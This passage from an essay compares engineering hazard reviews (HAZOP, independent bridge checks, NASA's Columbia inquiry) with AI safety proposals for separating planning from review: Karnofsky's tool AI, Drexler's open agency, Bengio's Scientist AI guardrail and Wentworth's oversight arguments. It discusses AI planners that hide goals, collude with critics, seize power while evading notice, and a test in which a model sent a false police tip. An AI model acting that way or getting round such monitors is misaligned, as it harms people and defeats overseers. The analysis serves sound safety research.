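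At that price the assessor can hardly redo the designers' analysis. The 61508 Association warns that the most serious failings tend to be in areas nobody has addressed, and that an assessor needs broad and deep knowledge to notice what is missing. A contact person from the project team is unlikely to produce evidence of a problem the team never thought of. Unlike a HAZOP team, though, the assessor is free to ask whether the requirements are complete, and often they aren't. The Association says designers commonly fail to specify how fast a safety function must respond, among other things. That would be a serious omission for the reactor, which has about 13 minutes between the loss of water and decomposition.

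### A second set of calculations

Bridge engineers go further in separating checkers from designers. Around 1970, bridges collapsed during construction at Milford Haven in Wales, over the Yarra in Melbourne, at Koblenz in Germany and over the Danube in Austria. The British firm Freeman Fox and Partners had designed the first two. Standards for Highways, which publishes the British rules for road structures, traces today's system of checks to these failures and to the government inquiry that followed, led by Alec Merrison. The ministry continued to examine a design's criteria and methods but not its computations, and required a certificate that somebody independent had checked the design and the computations.

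The strictness of the check depends on the structure's category, from 0 to 3. For simple structures, in categories 0 and 1, Bristol City Council's *Design and Check Certificate* allows the same person to lead both the design team and the check team. In category 2, a separate team does the check but may belong to the designers' firm. Category 3 covers complex or unusual structures, which another organization must check using its own calculations.

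A Category 3 checker works from the drawings, the specification and the *approval in principle*, a document that records the agreed basis and criteria for the design. The checker uses these to build a new model of the structure, calculate the forces in it, and compare them with the strength of each part. If the designers made an arithmetic mistake or built a bad computer model, their results should differ from the checker's.

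But the designer and the checker normally agree on the approval in principle before detailed design begins, and both then work from it. If it leaves out a load or relies on a faulty method, the two sets of calculations may match and both be wrong. This was a danger in 1970, because the rules for designing steel box girders were inadequate and a second engineer could have followed them as closely as the first. A Florida footbridge collapsed in 2018 even though an outside firm had checked it.

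The contract determines who pays for a Category 3 check. The client may pay, but often the designer or the building contractor hires the checker, who then depends for business on people who want the design to pass. Standards for Highways states that approval doesn't reduce anyone's legal responsibility for their own work.

In Germany, an experienced structural engineer licensed by one of the states must check the structural design of most larger buildings before construction. These *Prüfingenieure*, or checking engineers, date from the 1920s. They generally act on behalf of the building authority, though in some states owners may engage one directly. The owner ultimately pays, but a public scale sets the fee based on the building's cost and difficulty, so the owner can't shop around for a cheaper and quicker check. Checking engineers may not review a project they helped design.

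Unlike a Category 3 checker, a German checking engineer receives the designers' calculations along with the drawings. The engineer largely uses their own judgment to decide how much to recalculate. They may follow the designers' reasoning line by line, or build a separate model of the critical parts and compare the results. They usually inspect the construction as well. The German checker is financially more independent than many British ones but has to redo less of the analysis.

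### NASA and the loss of Columbia

NASA set up a program to independently verify and validate its software in 1993, partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger seven years earlier. It is based in Fairmont, West Virginia, far from the centers that build most of NASA's spacecraft. The program follows a definition of independence with technical, managerial and financial parts. Technical independence means the reviewers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem it has to solve. Managerial independence means they decide for themselves which parts to examine, and how. They are financially independent because their budget comes from the agency and the project under review doesn't control it.

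The reviewers receive the project's requirements, designs, code and test results. They ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will do anything it should not, and how it will respond under adverse conditions. To answer the last two questions, they need a model of the mission as well as the code. For example, software that fires a thruster at the wrong moment may be harmless in open space but disastrous during docking. The reviewers sometimes build simulators of the spacecraft and run the software on them. This takes a permanent staff, and NASA doesn't have enough reviewers to do it for all the code in every mission, so they concentrate on the software whose failure would matter most.

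The program didn't cover the kind of decision that led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers tried to get pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests.

In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organization as well as the foam strike. The managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget also controlled its technical requirements and could waive them. The safety staff depended on the program they were overseeing for much of their funding. The original requirements did not allow foam to come off, but it had done so on many earlier flights, and managers had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance problem. When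 a piece hit one of the boosters in October 2002, they didn't classify this as an in-flight anomaly. Engineers who were worried about Columbia had to prove it was in danger, although the usual rule is that somebody must show that a flight is safe.

The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority could grant waivers. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready for launch, analyze hazards across the whole system, and take charge of the FMEA. This is the clearest case in which investigators of a major accident wanted to take hazard analysis away from the people running a program.

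Their reason was that NASA's own engineers lacked power, not that outsiders would know more. The engineers knew about the foam and had asked the right question while the astronauts were still alive, but they lacked the power to get an answer. Separate funding and authority might have helped them, but would not have helped at T2 Laboratories, where nobody knew the crucial fact. The authority the board proposed would also have been a permanent body of engineers who knew the shuttle well and had continuing access to the program's data, so it would have had independent funding and power without having to learn the shuttle from scratch for each review.

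### What a distant reviewer has to rebuild

In general, the more independent a reviewer is of the designers, the more of their knowledge it has to rebuild to do a comparable analysis. A reviewer who lacks that knowledge can ask the designers for it, work it out again, or do without it. The outside assessor who spends two days on site mostly asks the designers and does without the rest. The Category 3 checker works it out again, which takes much more work.

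The cooling system of the invented reactor shows the difference. A HAZOP team could quickly learn from the designer that the solvent decomposes at 110 °C. An outside assessor could ask to see the laboratory report. A checker who received only the drawings and data sheets would have to recalculate the heat balance, and would independently discover how little time the operator has after the alarm. But if the data sheet gave the wrong decomposition temperature, the new calculation would be wrong too. To catch that error, the checker would need to repeat the laboratory work, which engineers checking a design rarely do.

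For AI plans, the equivalent choice is how much of the planner's work the reviewer sees. A reviewer that can question the planner and read its reasoning is roughly in the position of a HAZOP team. It can work quickly and without much knowledge of its own, but it starts from the planner's assumptions about the world. A reviewer that sees only the goal and the finished plan is closer to a Category 3 checker and has to predict the consequences itself. Using another company's model as the reviewer would provide organizational independence, but it wouldn't determine whether the reviewer sees the planner's reasoning.

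This bears on the claim that dividing the roles would reduce total world modeling. A Category 3 check adds a second model of the same bridge, and clients accept the expense because they want that model to be separate from the designers'. HAZOP avoids most of this duplication, but only by having the designer take part in the review.

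## The case for separating planning from hazard review

A HAZOP or a Category 3 check takes people a lot of time. An AI reviewer could take far less work to set up and use, because a developer can often get one by giving an existing model a different prompt. That makes it practical to separate planning from review more strictly than engineers usually do. Several proposals for doing this divide planning from review at different points, but none relies on a planner that knows little about the world.

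### A tool that reports instead of acting

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about superintelligent AI, for neglecting the simple option of building AI that recommends actions without taking them. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another, and the program never drives the car. Karnofsky called this kind of software a *tool*. He used *agent* for software that works out the best action and then carries it out.

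A year earlier, in an exchange of emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had discussed what such a tool would look like inside. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, thought superintelligent AI could well kill everyone. Karnofsky sent him a short program, which does the following:

1. Work out from the user's request what would count as a good result.
2. Take each possible action in turn and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
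3. Score the outcome and remember the action with the best score so far.
4. When no actions are left, report the best one, with predictions of what it would lead to.

An agent could have the same first three steps but carry out the action in the fourth. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, because it only calculates and displays a result and has no instruction to bring that result about. It can also report that more data would improve the answer, and a person can decide whether to collect it. Karnofsky also suspected that any intelligent system has to consider and score actions before taking them. If so, programmers could keep those steps and leave out the last one.

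This arrangement separates planning from acting but not from prediction, since the second step has to predict the outcome of every action the program considers. Karnofsky told Tallinn that the prediction function was the only part that would need to do more than people and computers already could. Tallinn answered that it was also the part that worried him.

The reviewer in this scheme is the person who reads the report. If the model in the Philadelphia test had been a tool, it would have displayed the tip it proposed to send, and almost anyone could have seen that it shouldn't go to the police. The scoring step would not have needed to penalize the plan for the trouble it would cause investigators. In that sense, Karnofsky's idea of a tool comes close to the bold claim that a planner may ignore side effects.

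But a planner can ignore side effects either by giving them no weight when it chooses a plan or by failing to predict them. Only the first would be acceptable in Karnofsky's tool, because a person can object to a side effect that the report displays or that is obvious from the plan itself, as in Philadelphia. If a report on the invented reactor recommended a cheaper cooling system without mentioning how fast the liquid heats up, its reader would be no better able to spot the hazard than a HAZOP team without a chemist.

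Tallinn mainly objected that the tool would not stay a tool, because someone could attach a simple "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best next action and carried out each answer. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work and that the tool would be very dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user. The institute replied that the program's short function names hid most of the difficulty.

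### Engineering design as the model of a planning task

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the most detailed proposal. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, expects that advanced AI could consist of many services with limited tasks, without needing a single agent that pursues goals in the world. His main example of planning is engineering design, in which an engineer has to turn limited materials, time and money into something that works and that people find acceptable.

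Drexler admits that an AI design service looks like the kind of system people fear, because it would have to understand the world, form plans and talk to its users. He therefore proposes dividing the job among components. One discusses with the client what to build, using ordinary language and sketches. Another turns the result into a technical specification and asks the client when something is unclear. The core of the system then generates a candidate design, simulates it, scores it and tries again. Designs that score well must still pass an AI-assisted screening and a comparison with competing designs before anyone builds them. Experience with the finished products then informs later designs.

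For the reactor, the core might generate a thousand cooling systems, simulate a loss of water in each, and discard those in which the liquid reaches 110 °C within an hour. This is already hazard analysis inside the planner. Drexler wants candidates scored against constraints as well as objectives, including constraints that are "tacit and general", such as the unstated wish that the plant should not poison the river. The screening is an additional step, and it would still be needed because simulating a loss of water doesn't show what happens when the wrong liquid arrives, unless someone or something simulates that too.

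Drexler proposes representing such unstated wishes with models that predict what people would approve or disapprove of. The design service could use these models to drop options whose predictable side effects are bad enough. It should also thoroughly explore a proposal's possible risks, failure modes and "perverse consequences" and report them to users and regulators. Engineers would recognize this as a hazard analysis, though Drexler doesn't prescribe a method like HAZOP for it.

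Part of the argument is about AI systems that might pursue their own aims. In Drexler's scheme, no component has the task of improving itself or of steering the world toward some preferred state. Developers would also tend to select against components that spent effort on anything except their task. This may well reduce the danger of a scheming planner, but it does little about ordinary engineering hazards. A missing alarm can kill people even if no part of the system is pursuing its own aims. In a related warning, Drexler says that systems can do great harm by giving people what they think they want.

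The report's other relevant case is medical research. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer and starts stealing resources and kidnapping people to experiment on. Drexler replies that curing cancer isn't one task. Some people develop laboratory techniques, others run experiments or allocate money, and regulators, physicians and patients all have a say. AI systems could take over much of the technical and managerial work without running the whole effort. They could also describe each proposal's expected effects on people, so that the people overseeing the research could judge a complex plan by its consequences.

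Drexler's closest idea to hazard review is to have AI systems examine "the scope and effects of proposed plans" in an implicitly adversarial arrangement. Drexler says this approach "scales to superintelligent proposers and critics." Human reviewers would fall behind as planners improved, but developers can build better critics with the same technology that gives them better planners. Drexler also doubts that proposers and critics would conspire, since deceptive collusion would need "peculiar and fragile preconditions."

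But even if planners and critics improve equally, critics may not find the same share of hazards. A planner needs to find only one route to its goal, while a critic has to consider everything else the plan might lead to. For example, a chemist can propose a molecule that blocks one protein without knowing what it does to the liver. Sometimes the critic has the easier job, such as checking whether a bridge can carry its load. Drexler's claim is more convincing for hazards that a critic can confirm with a calculation than for those that depend on how thousands of people will react.

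### Many plans, most of them discarded

Drexler developed the idea in a later essay, *The Open Agency Model*. By then large language models could produce many different answers to one prompt, and people routinely threw most of them away. He proposes treating plans the same way. A person gives a goal to several generative models, which return a range of plans. Separate critics compare and evaluate them and help people choose. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while monitors watch the results and prompt revisions.

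Drexler recommends this separation for work such as building a factory or developing a drug, which takes many skills and a long time, but not for driving a car or playing a board game, where one system has to react quickly. Organizations already divide large projects among planners, managers, auditors and others, and Drexler thinks that merging these roles into a single opaque process would have serious disadvantages without really simplifying the work.

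The architecture in Drexler's essay describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A large and very capable model could in principle fill any or all of the roles. Drexler does not promise that a planner or a critic can get by with a small world model, and the earlier report has a section on how broad knowledge of the world can support the safe performance of a narrow task. Drexler therefore offers no support for separating the roles in order to reduce the total amount of world modeling.

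Separating planning from hazard review lets a reviewer reject a plan with little lost work. A late engineering review has only one expensive design to judge, so the reviewer is under pressure to approve it. If a planner can write twenty plans in an afternoon, the reviewer can be much stricter.

Suppose that ten of the twenty plans contain a serious hazard. Two imaginary reviewers go through them, and someone then picks one of the remaining plans at random:

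| | Hazardous plans left | Safe plans left | Chance of picking a hazardous plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer: rejects 5 hazardous plans and 1 safe one | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| Strict reviewer: rejects 9 hazardous plans and 6 safe ones | 1 | 4 | 20% |

The strict reviewer rejects 60 percent of safe plans. That would be intolerable for a firm with only one design, but with twenty plans, four safe ones remain, and the chance of choosing a hazardous plan falls by almost half.

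The gain would be smaller if the choice were not random. A cooling system without a low-flow alarm is cheaper than one with it, so if the reviewer misses a hazardous plan, that plan may look best to the client. And if all twenty plans come from the same model, they may all contain the same hazard, and discarding nineteen of them would then achieve nothing. Drexler asks for diverse planners and independent critics, which should help with shared hazards to the extent that they really are different.

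### What the other parts get to see

Any agent needs a goal, some knowledge of its situation, an ability to plan and a means of acting. These are hard to separate in a single person, but people often supply them to one another. A family that wants a house has the goal, an architect draws the plans, and a builder carries them out. The architect need not want to live there. Similarly, an AI planner might take a goal and a description of the situation from outside and return a plan, without having a goal of its own.

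When different parties handle these parts, they have to pass the plan along in a form the recipient can use. Drexler counts this as a gain in transparency. A single agent might keep its plan in internal states that nobody can interpret, whereas an open agency has to write the plan down, which gives a reviewer something like an engineer's drawing. If a planner explains its plan badly, that is a good reason to reject the plan.

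A plan can be easy to read even when its consequences are hard to predict, as with the reactor's piping diagram. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong objected to Karnofsky that a powerful AI's best plan might be a list of steps like funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, so people would depend on the AI's own summary to judge it. An independent reviewer partly answers this objection because it can produce a second summary without relying on the planner's, but it has to predict the consequences itself, as a Category 3 checker does.

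The plan carried out must also be the plan that was reviewed, and Flixborough showed how a later change can undermine a review. An AI agent that improvises when a step fails could depart from an approved plan within seconds. Drexler's small steps and monitors are meant to catch such departures, and a cautious operator would send any substantial change back to the reviewer.

### A reviewer with no stake in the plan

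An AI planner could have the same conflict of interest as NASA's shuttle managers if its developers reward it for plans that reach their goal, because every hazard it reports is a reason not to go ahead with the plan. Drexler thinks developers can avoid the worst of this conflict by not rewarding a planner for getting its advice accepted. As a further safeguard, they can train a separate reviewer to predict harm, without rewarding it when plans succeed.

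Separating planning from hazard review removes one conflict of interest, but others may remain. A company that sells a planner would probably prefer a reviewer that passes most of its plans, and it may also train the reviewer. British bridge checkers face a similar conflict when the building contractor hires them. A developer could also make the opposite mistake by rewarding a reviewer for every objection, and the reviewer would soon object to everything.

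Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would go further and use a reviewer that has no goals at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called *Scientist AI*, which would explain what it observes and answer questions about it without trying to change anything. Among other uses, it could serve as a *guardrail* that checks another AI's proposed actions before they take effect.

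Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. To judge a plan, it would consider how likely harm is under each theory and take the average, giving more weight to the more probable theories:

P(harm if the plan goes ahead) = sum over all theories of P(theory, given the data) × P(harm under that theory).

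The weight of a theory depends on how well it fits the data and on how short it is. If two theories fit equally well, each extra bit needed to write one of them down halves its weight.

The accident at T2 Laboratories shows what averaging could add. Imagine a plan to make larger batches in a reactor of that kind. On one theory only the intended reaction can occur, and the chance of an explosion is 0.01 percent. On another, the solvent also reacts at high temperatures, and the chance is 20 percent. All earlier batches stayed cool, so the data fit both theories equally well, but the second takes five more bits to describe. It therefore gets 1/32 of the weight of the first:

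| Theory | Weight | Chance of explosion | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the intended reaction | 97% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| A further reaction at high temperatures | 3% | 20% | 0.61% |

The estimated chance of an explosion is about 0.6 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely theory. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 percent would block the plan. A reviewer that relied only on the more likely theory would report 0.01 percent and let the plan through.

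These numbers are invented, and the method works only if the world model generates the theory of a further reaction. Nobody can list all possible theories, so in practice a neural network would have to approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers have tried the necessary techniques only on small, specialized theories and have yet to show whether the techniques can be scaled up.

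The guardrail also needs a way to determine what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues propose that it estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule. In the Philadelphia test, the instructions prohibited sending anything destructive. This could be read as covering only damage to data or websites, which would allow a false tip, or as also covering wasting the time of people investigating a murder. Because the second reading is plausible, this guardrail should have blocked the tip, even though no rule mentioned forms. The drawback is that a vague rule has many plausible readings, and some of them would forbid harmless actions.

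### Why predicting may be safer than planning

The proposal's main argument for separation is that a reviewer can be safer than a planner. Many plans may satisfy the same request, so a planner has to choose among them, and a hidden aim could influence the choice. A reviewer answers questions about probability, which have only one correct answer for a given set of data and theories, so a system trained to give that answer ideally has no choice to make. It would also keep no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a long-term scheme to develop.

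Because of this difference, Bengio and colleagues warn that asking their own system, Scientist AI, for plans of action could bring back some of the dangers of agents. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it, much as Tallinn had feared for Karnofsky's tool. Bengio and colleagues propose addressing both problems by having another copy of the system check the questions and answers for harm.

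The argument has some gaps, which its proponents acknowledge. A trained network only approximates the correct answer, and a question that assumes something impossible has no single correct answer. They would have the guardrail reject such questions. A forecast can also help cause what it predicts, as when a prediction of a bank run frightens the bank's customers. To avoid this, they suggest asking what would happen if nobody ever read the answer. This is easier for a hazard reviewer than for most forecasters, because a question about the effects of a plan not yet approved is already hypothetical.

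Removing a reviewer's goals does not reduce its knowledge. To keep the planner from getting around the guardrail, Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards". The proposal therefore calls for a second system at least as capable as the first, and does not reduce the total amount of world modeling.

They describe the guardrail as a complement to the safety measures already built into the planner, not a replacement for them, and doubt that it can guarantee safety if the planner hides its goals. They suspect that stronger guarantees would require limits on how developers design the planner. They would also use the guardrail during the planner's training, to point out dangerous cases and suggest safer behavior.

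A blocked action and a probability are much less useful than a HAZOP worksheet to someone who has to improve a plan. The reactor's operator needs to know that the solvent may react, not just that the risk is 0.6 percent. Bengio and colleagues intend the system to explain its estimates and to let people question each step of an explanation. If that works, the guardrail could list hazards and their causes, which a planner would need in order to remove the hazards.

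### What LawZero has built

The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no trial of the guardrail. It describes two versions. For the one that could be ready sooner, developers would adapt an existing language model to produce short explanations and estimates of risk, but the model would still have learned by imitating people, who have goals and sometimes lie. The slower version is a full Scientist AI, trained from scratch to explain data.

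To build an honest AI, Bengio launched the organization LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Canada and Germany have since promised up to $300 million more, according to PR Newswire's *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*. By July 2026, LawZero had a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for a non-agentic AI that would watch other models and block them when necessary, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). In November, Be Giant reported that researchers were still building the honest AI.

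The public case for the guardrail therefore rests mainly on its design. A safety case can explain why a reviewer without goals should give honest estimates, but an honest reviewer may still overlook a hazard. To find out how often, someone would have to test the guardrail on plans with known hazards and on harmless plans, and count how many of each it blocks.

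## The case that a separate reviewer cannot make up for a careless planner

Most critics of the claim that a planner may ignore side effects because a reviewer will catch them doubt that a reviewer could find enough of the hazards a careless planner leaves behind, though they don't object to review itself. A reviewer has to think of a hazard to look for it, and if the planner never considered that hazard, its reasoning won't contain any trace of it.

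### Someone has to fill in the blank

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, responded to Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He accepted that such a tool might turn out to be the best design, but not that it would be simple. He called four components of Karnofsky's short program "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work. The program has to understand what the user wants, predict what each action would lead to, find a good plan without trying every possible one, and explain that plan to the user.

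To propose a cooling system for a reactor, a planner must be able to predict how the water and valves will behave, and it could use much the same knowledge to predict what happens when the water stops. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed how far related abilities can be separated in a written conversation in September 2021. Yudkowsky said that nobody could build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Ngo thought that abilities that go together in people might separate in AI, so that a system could understand the world better than people do and still be much worse at pursuing goals in it. They were mostly arguing about whether an AI scientist would be close to being able to take over the world, but the car comparison applies at least as well to predicting hazards. If predicting side effects is that similar to predicting intended effects,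 designers save little effort by leaving side effects out of the planner.

Some recent mathematics supports the idea that a capable planner must know a good deal about the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent is good enough at reaching many different goals with many steps, an observer can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment from its choices alone. The observer offers the agent two goals and sees which one it pursues, since a competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve. If an action has a certain result with probability *p*, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))), where *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle and *δ* is how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents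 Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything around them. But the formula guarantees little about rare hazards. With *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.2, the error for an even chance is at most 8 percentage points, which is still informative. For a result with a probability of 0.1 percent, the limit is 0.5 points, five times the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that this result can happen at all. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn rare transitions, that agents that look only one step ahead need no such model, and that having a model doesn't prove that an agent plans with it.

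It is also hard to explain a plan so that people can check it. In Yudkowsky's example, the full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, a planner might propose a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, and people could not tell whether the protein would fold as predicted. AI systems have since become good at predicting how proteins fold, so a reviewer with such a system could now check much of that claim. This strengthens the case for AI reviewers, but it does not help a person who hoped to judge the plan by reading a report.

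Karnofsky replied in the comments that the tool could also answer questions like "What will be its effect on ___?", using a fixed procedure with no goal of its own. People would keep asking questions and adjusting the program until the plan looked safe, and only then carry it out by other means. Yudkowsky answered that any action has far too many effects to list, so the tool would have to account for which ones people care about. A plan to free up computer storage might overwrite everyone's music, and a tool that didn't account for people valuing music might not report the loss. If it reported every change to every file, the report would be too long for anyone to finish.

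Karnofsky thought that ordinary software routinely handles this. Google Maps doesn't think like a person, yet it shows a driver what a route involves. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and anyone would struggle to say why it recommended a particular film. Google Maps works well because its makers know what drivers care about. A HAZOP team reviewing a familiar plant is in a similar position, since its members know that a burst vessel matters and a slightly warm pipe probably doesn't. With an unfamiliar plan, somebody still has to fill in the blank in Karnofsky's question.

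### A bomb in the garage

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2020) imagines someone asking GPT-N, a future version of OpenAI's language models, to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build at home. The generator works, and the user puts the plans online. The user never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but nothing prompted it to raise the subject. Soon anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead in a garage, and it is too late to withdraw the plans.

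Nothing in the generator fails, and GPT-N doesn't hide anything. Wentworth concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on a person asking the right questions. Asking them gets harder as the AI becomes more useful, because people most want help with problems too complicated for them, and they are least likely to see the dangers in those problems.

Wentworth would rather have designers deal with the danger than users. An ordinary table saw is safe only if its operator is careful, but some saws now stop automatically when skin touches the blade. Their designers had to get this right once, whereas users of ordinary saws have to be careful every time. If 1,000 people a year ask for designs with a hidden danger, and 99 percent of them think of the crucial question, ten dangerous designs still get through each year.

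A commenter objected that nothing is perfectly safe and that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learn how accidents happen. If the ten dangerous designs fell to five the next year and kept halving, only about 20 would ever get through. That would be a good record for most products but a terrible one for garage warheads, so the objection holds only for accidents that people can survive and learn from.

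The saw supports the other side of the argument quite well. Its motor drives the blade through whatever is in the way, and a separate sensor detects the finger, so the safeguard makes up for a cutting mechanism that has none of its own. This works because the danger is simple and the designers knew about it beforehand, whereas the owner of the fusion generator didn't know what danger to guard against.

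Another commenter suggested how a planner might become careless. A language model learns to imitate what people have written. If 99 out of 100 inventors of such a generator noticed the danger and kept quiet, only the hundredth would publish, and a model asked to continue an article on how to build the generator would imitate that inventor. Developers now also train their models to refuse help with weapons, so a current assistant might well bring up weapons without being asked. But that training makes the planner more careful, which is what Wentworth wants.

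One reader saw the story as a case of dangerous technology in too many hands and thought the remedy was to control access to such models. That might limit the damage, but someone would still have to recognize which designs were dangerous.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asked Wentworth whether the AI mattered to the story at all, since an inventor could spend years working on the same generator without AI and overlook the same danger. Wentworth basically agreed. Byrnes said that ordinary measures would then reduce the problem, such as compulsory training for inventors, structured interviews about unexpected consequences, and red teams that try to break or abuse a design. He added that these measures would not eliminate the problem, but that no AI could eliminate it either, because no AI will ever be omniscient. Wentworth replied that as a system becomes able to design more complicated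 machines, it also has to get better at noticing subtle problems.

Wentworth's and Drexler's positions are closer than they may sound. HAZOP is more or less a structured interview, and it works fairly well on plants that somebody on the team understands. Wentworth is thinking of machines that nobody on the team understands, where humans would run out of answers even if they asked good questions. His argument leaves open whether the planner or a separate AI reviewer notices the problems, as long as the reviewer improves as fast as the planner, as Drexler expects AI critics to.

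### Would guide words have led to the bomb?

Guide words are meant to prompt questions that nobody would otherwise ask, so the fusion generator is a fair test of them. Suppose a HAZOP team has the drawings, and the central node is intended to fuse fuel at a steady rate that yields ten kilowatts. The guide word MORE gives "more fusion than intended". A physicist on the team would ask how much more is possible, and if the answer were "all the fuel at once", somebody would soon raise the possibility of a bomb.

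But if the generator as drawn shuts itself down whenever it runs too fast, the team could correctly write that this deviation is harmless and go on to the next row. The danger in Wentworth's story comes from people who rebuild the machine on purpose, while a HAZOP team normally looks for faults and mistakes.

The team would do better to treat the whole plan as a procedure, in which the owner builds the generator, tests it, and puts the design online for other people to build. If the team treats publication as a node, the guide word OTHER THAN gives "people build something other than a generator", which is almost the missing question. So guide words could have led the team to the bomb, but only if someone had counted publication as part of the plan. An engineer hired to check a generator might well have analyzed only the machine.

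After that, the team would need an answer. GPT-N has information about the bomb and would provide it, so the team would be better off than a HAZOP team at T2 Laboratories would have been, since nobody there knew about the second reaction. In this story, it would have been enough for someone to read patiently through a list of guide words.

Wentworth doesn't expect real cases to be so convenient. In a later discussion, a reader pointed out that even the right question is useless to people who can't evaluate the answer. If an AI tells a homeowner that nobody could make a bomb from the design, and supports this with ten pages of plasma physics, the homeowner is hardly better informed. Wentworth agreed, and also rejected having an AI suggest the questions, because people would have trouble judging the suggestions and acting on a malicious AI's advice even once could do permanent damage.

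### Thoughts the planner never had

A reviewer who doesn't know what to ask might instead look for signs of trouble in the planner's reasoning. Wentworth (2022), in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, argues that this would miss the most likely kind of catastrophe. The Hawaii chaff flower died out as a side effect of nearby construction, and someone who could have read the builders' minds would have found little about the flower. Wentworth guesses that at least 99 percent of the extinctions people cause happen this way, and thinks an AI could likewise wipe out humanity through some large project without ever thinking about killing anyone. The reviewer would then have to predict the plan's consequences without any help from the planner's reasoning.

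The same is true of much smaller accidents. If the model in the Philadelphia test did not consider the police, a reviewer searching its reasoning for bad intentions would have found none, even if the problem was obvious from the form.

In the comments, leogao separated the possibilities according to what the AI itself knows. Applied to a planner and its reviewer, they look like this:

| What the planner knows | Is the hazard in its reasoning? | What could reveal it |
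|---|---|---|
| It intends the harm | Probably, perhaps in disguise | A reviewer who sees through the disguise |
| It foresees the harm but doesn't care | Probably | An honest answer from the planner |
| It could have foreseen the harm but didn't | No | Someone else's prediction |
| It could not have foreseen the harm with any amount of care | No | Perhaps nothing, until the harm happens |

If a planner foresees the harm and doesn't care, people need a way to get it to report what it knows. Researchers call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, and Wentworth agreed that a reliable solution would be valuable. It would not help with a planner that is merely negligent, because that planner hasn't foreseen the harm and so can't report it.

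A very capable planner might know everything it needs to predict a side effect and still never make the prediction. The commenter Donald Hobson expected such a planner to keep track of every consequence that might matter to its goal, surely including human extinction. Wentworth replied only, "Lazy data structures." Programmers call a computation lazy if the program carries it out only when it needs the result. Hobson answered that, without some very general rule of thumb, the planner would have to consider extinction explicitly to find out whether it mattered. That is plausible for extinction, which would affect almost any goal, but much less plausible for a false tip to the police, which made no difference to whether the model completed its task.

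Another commenter, Buck, thought that an AI could hardly seize power without thinking about how to keep people from noticing, because people would be watching for attempts to do so. Buck also suggested asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the outcome of its proposals. Wentworth doubted that organizations would bother to ask, and that anyone knew how to train an AI to answer from its own knowledge of the world rather than produce text that sounds like an answer. Both doubts were more justified in 2022, when the standard example was GPT-3, than they are now that people routinely ask AI models what is wrong with a plan. But Wentworth also pointed out that Buck's question misses effects that people would never notice but would object to if they did.

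William_S proposed rewarding an AI for writing a critique that convinces people they would be unhappy with a plan's results. This AI would have to work out the consequences itself, so it could find hazards the planner had never considered. It might also learn to talk people out of good plans. William_S thought preventing this would take something like a debate between AI systems, but considered the problem hard but potentially solvable. The proposal avoids the difficulty in Wentworth's title because the reviewer doesn't depend on the planner's thoughts, though it does need a good world model of its own.

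### When safe plans are rare

A planner's carelessness also affects how good the reviewer has to be. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation in which Wentworth considers asking an AI for plans to cure cancer. Most plans that work would involve gaining a lot of power and resources, and most ways of doing that are bad for people. The reviewer would have to recognize the bad plans and read a great many of them before reaching a good one. Wentworth thinks many people instead imagine that about half of 100 such plans would be reasonable.

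The strict reviewer from the earlier example with twenty plans shows how much this matters. That reviewer rejects 90 percent of hazardous plans and 60 percent of safe ones, and someone then picks at random from those that remain:

| Safe plans among those the planner writes | Chance of picking a hazardous plan after review |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% |
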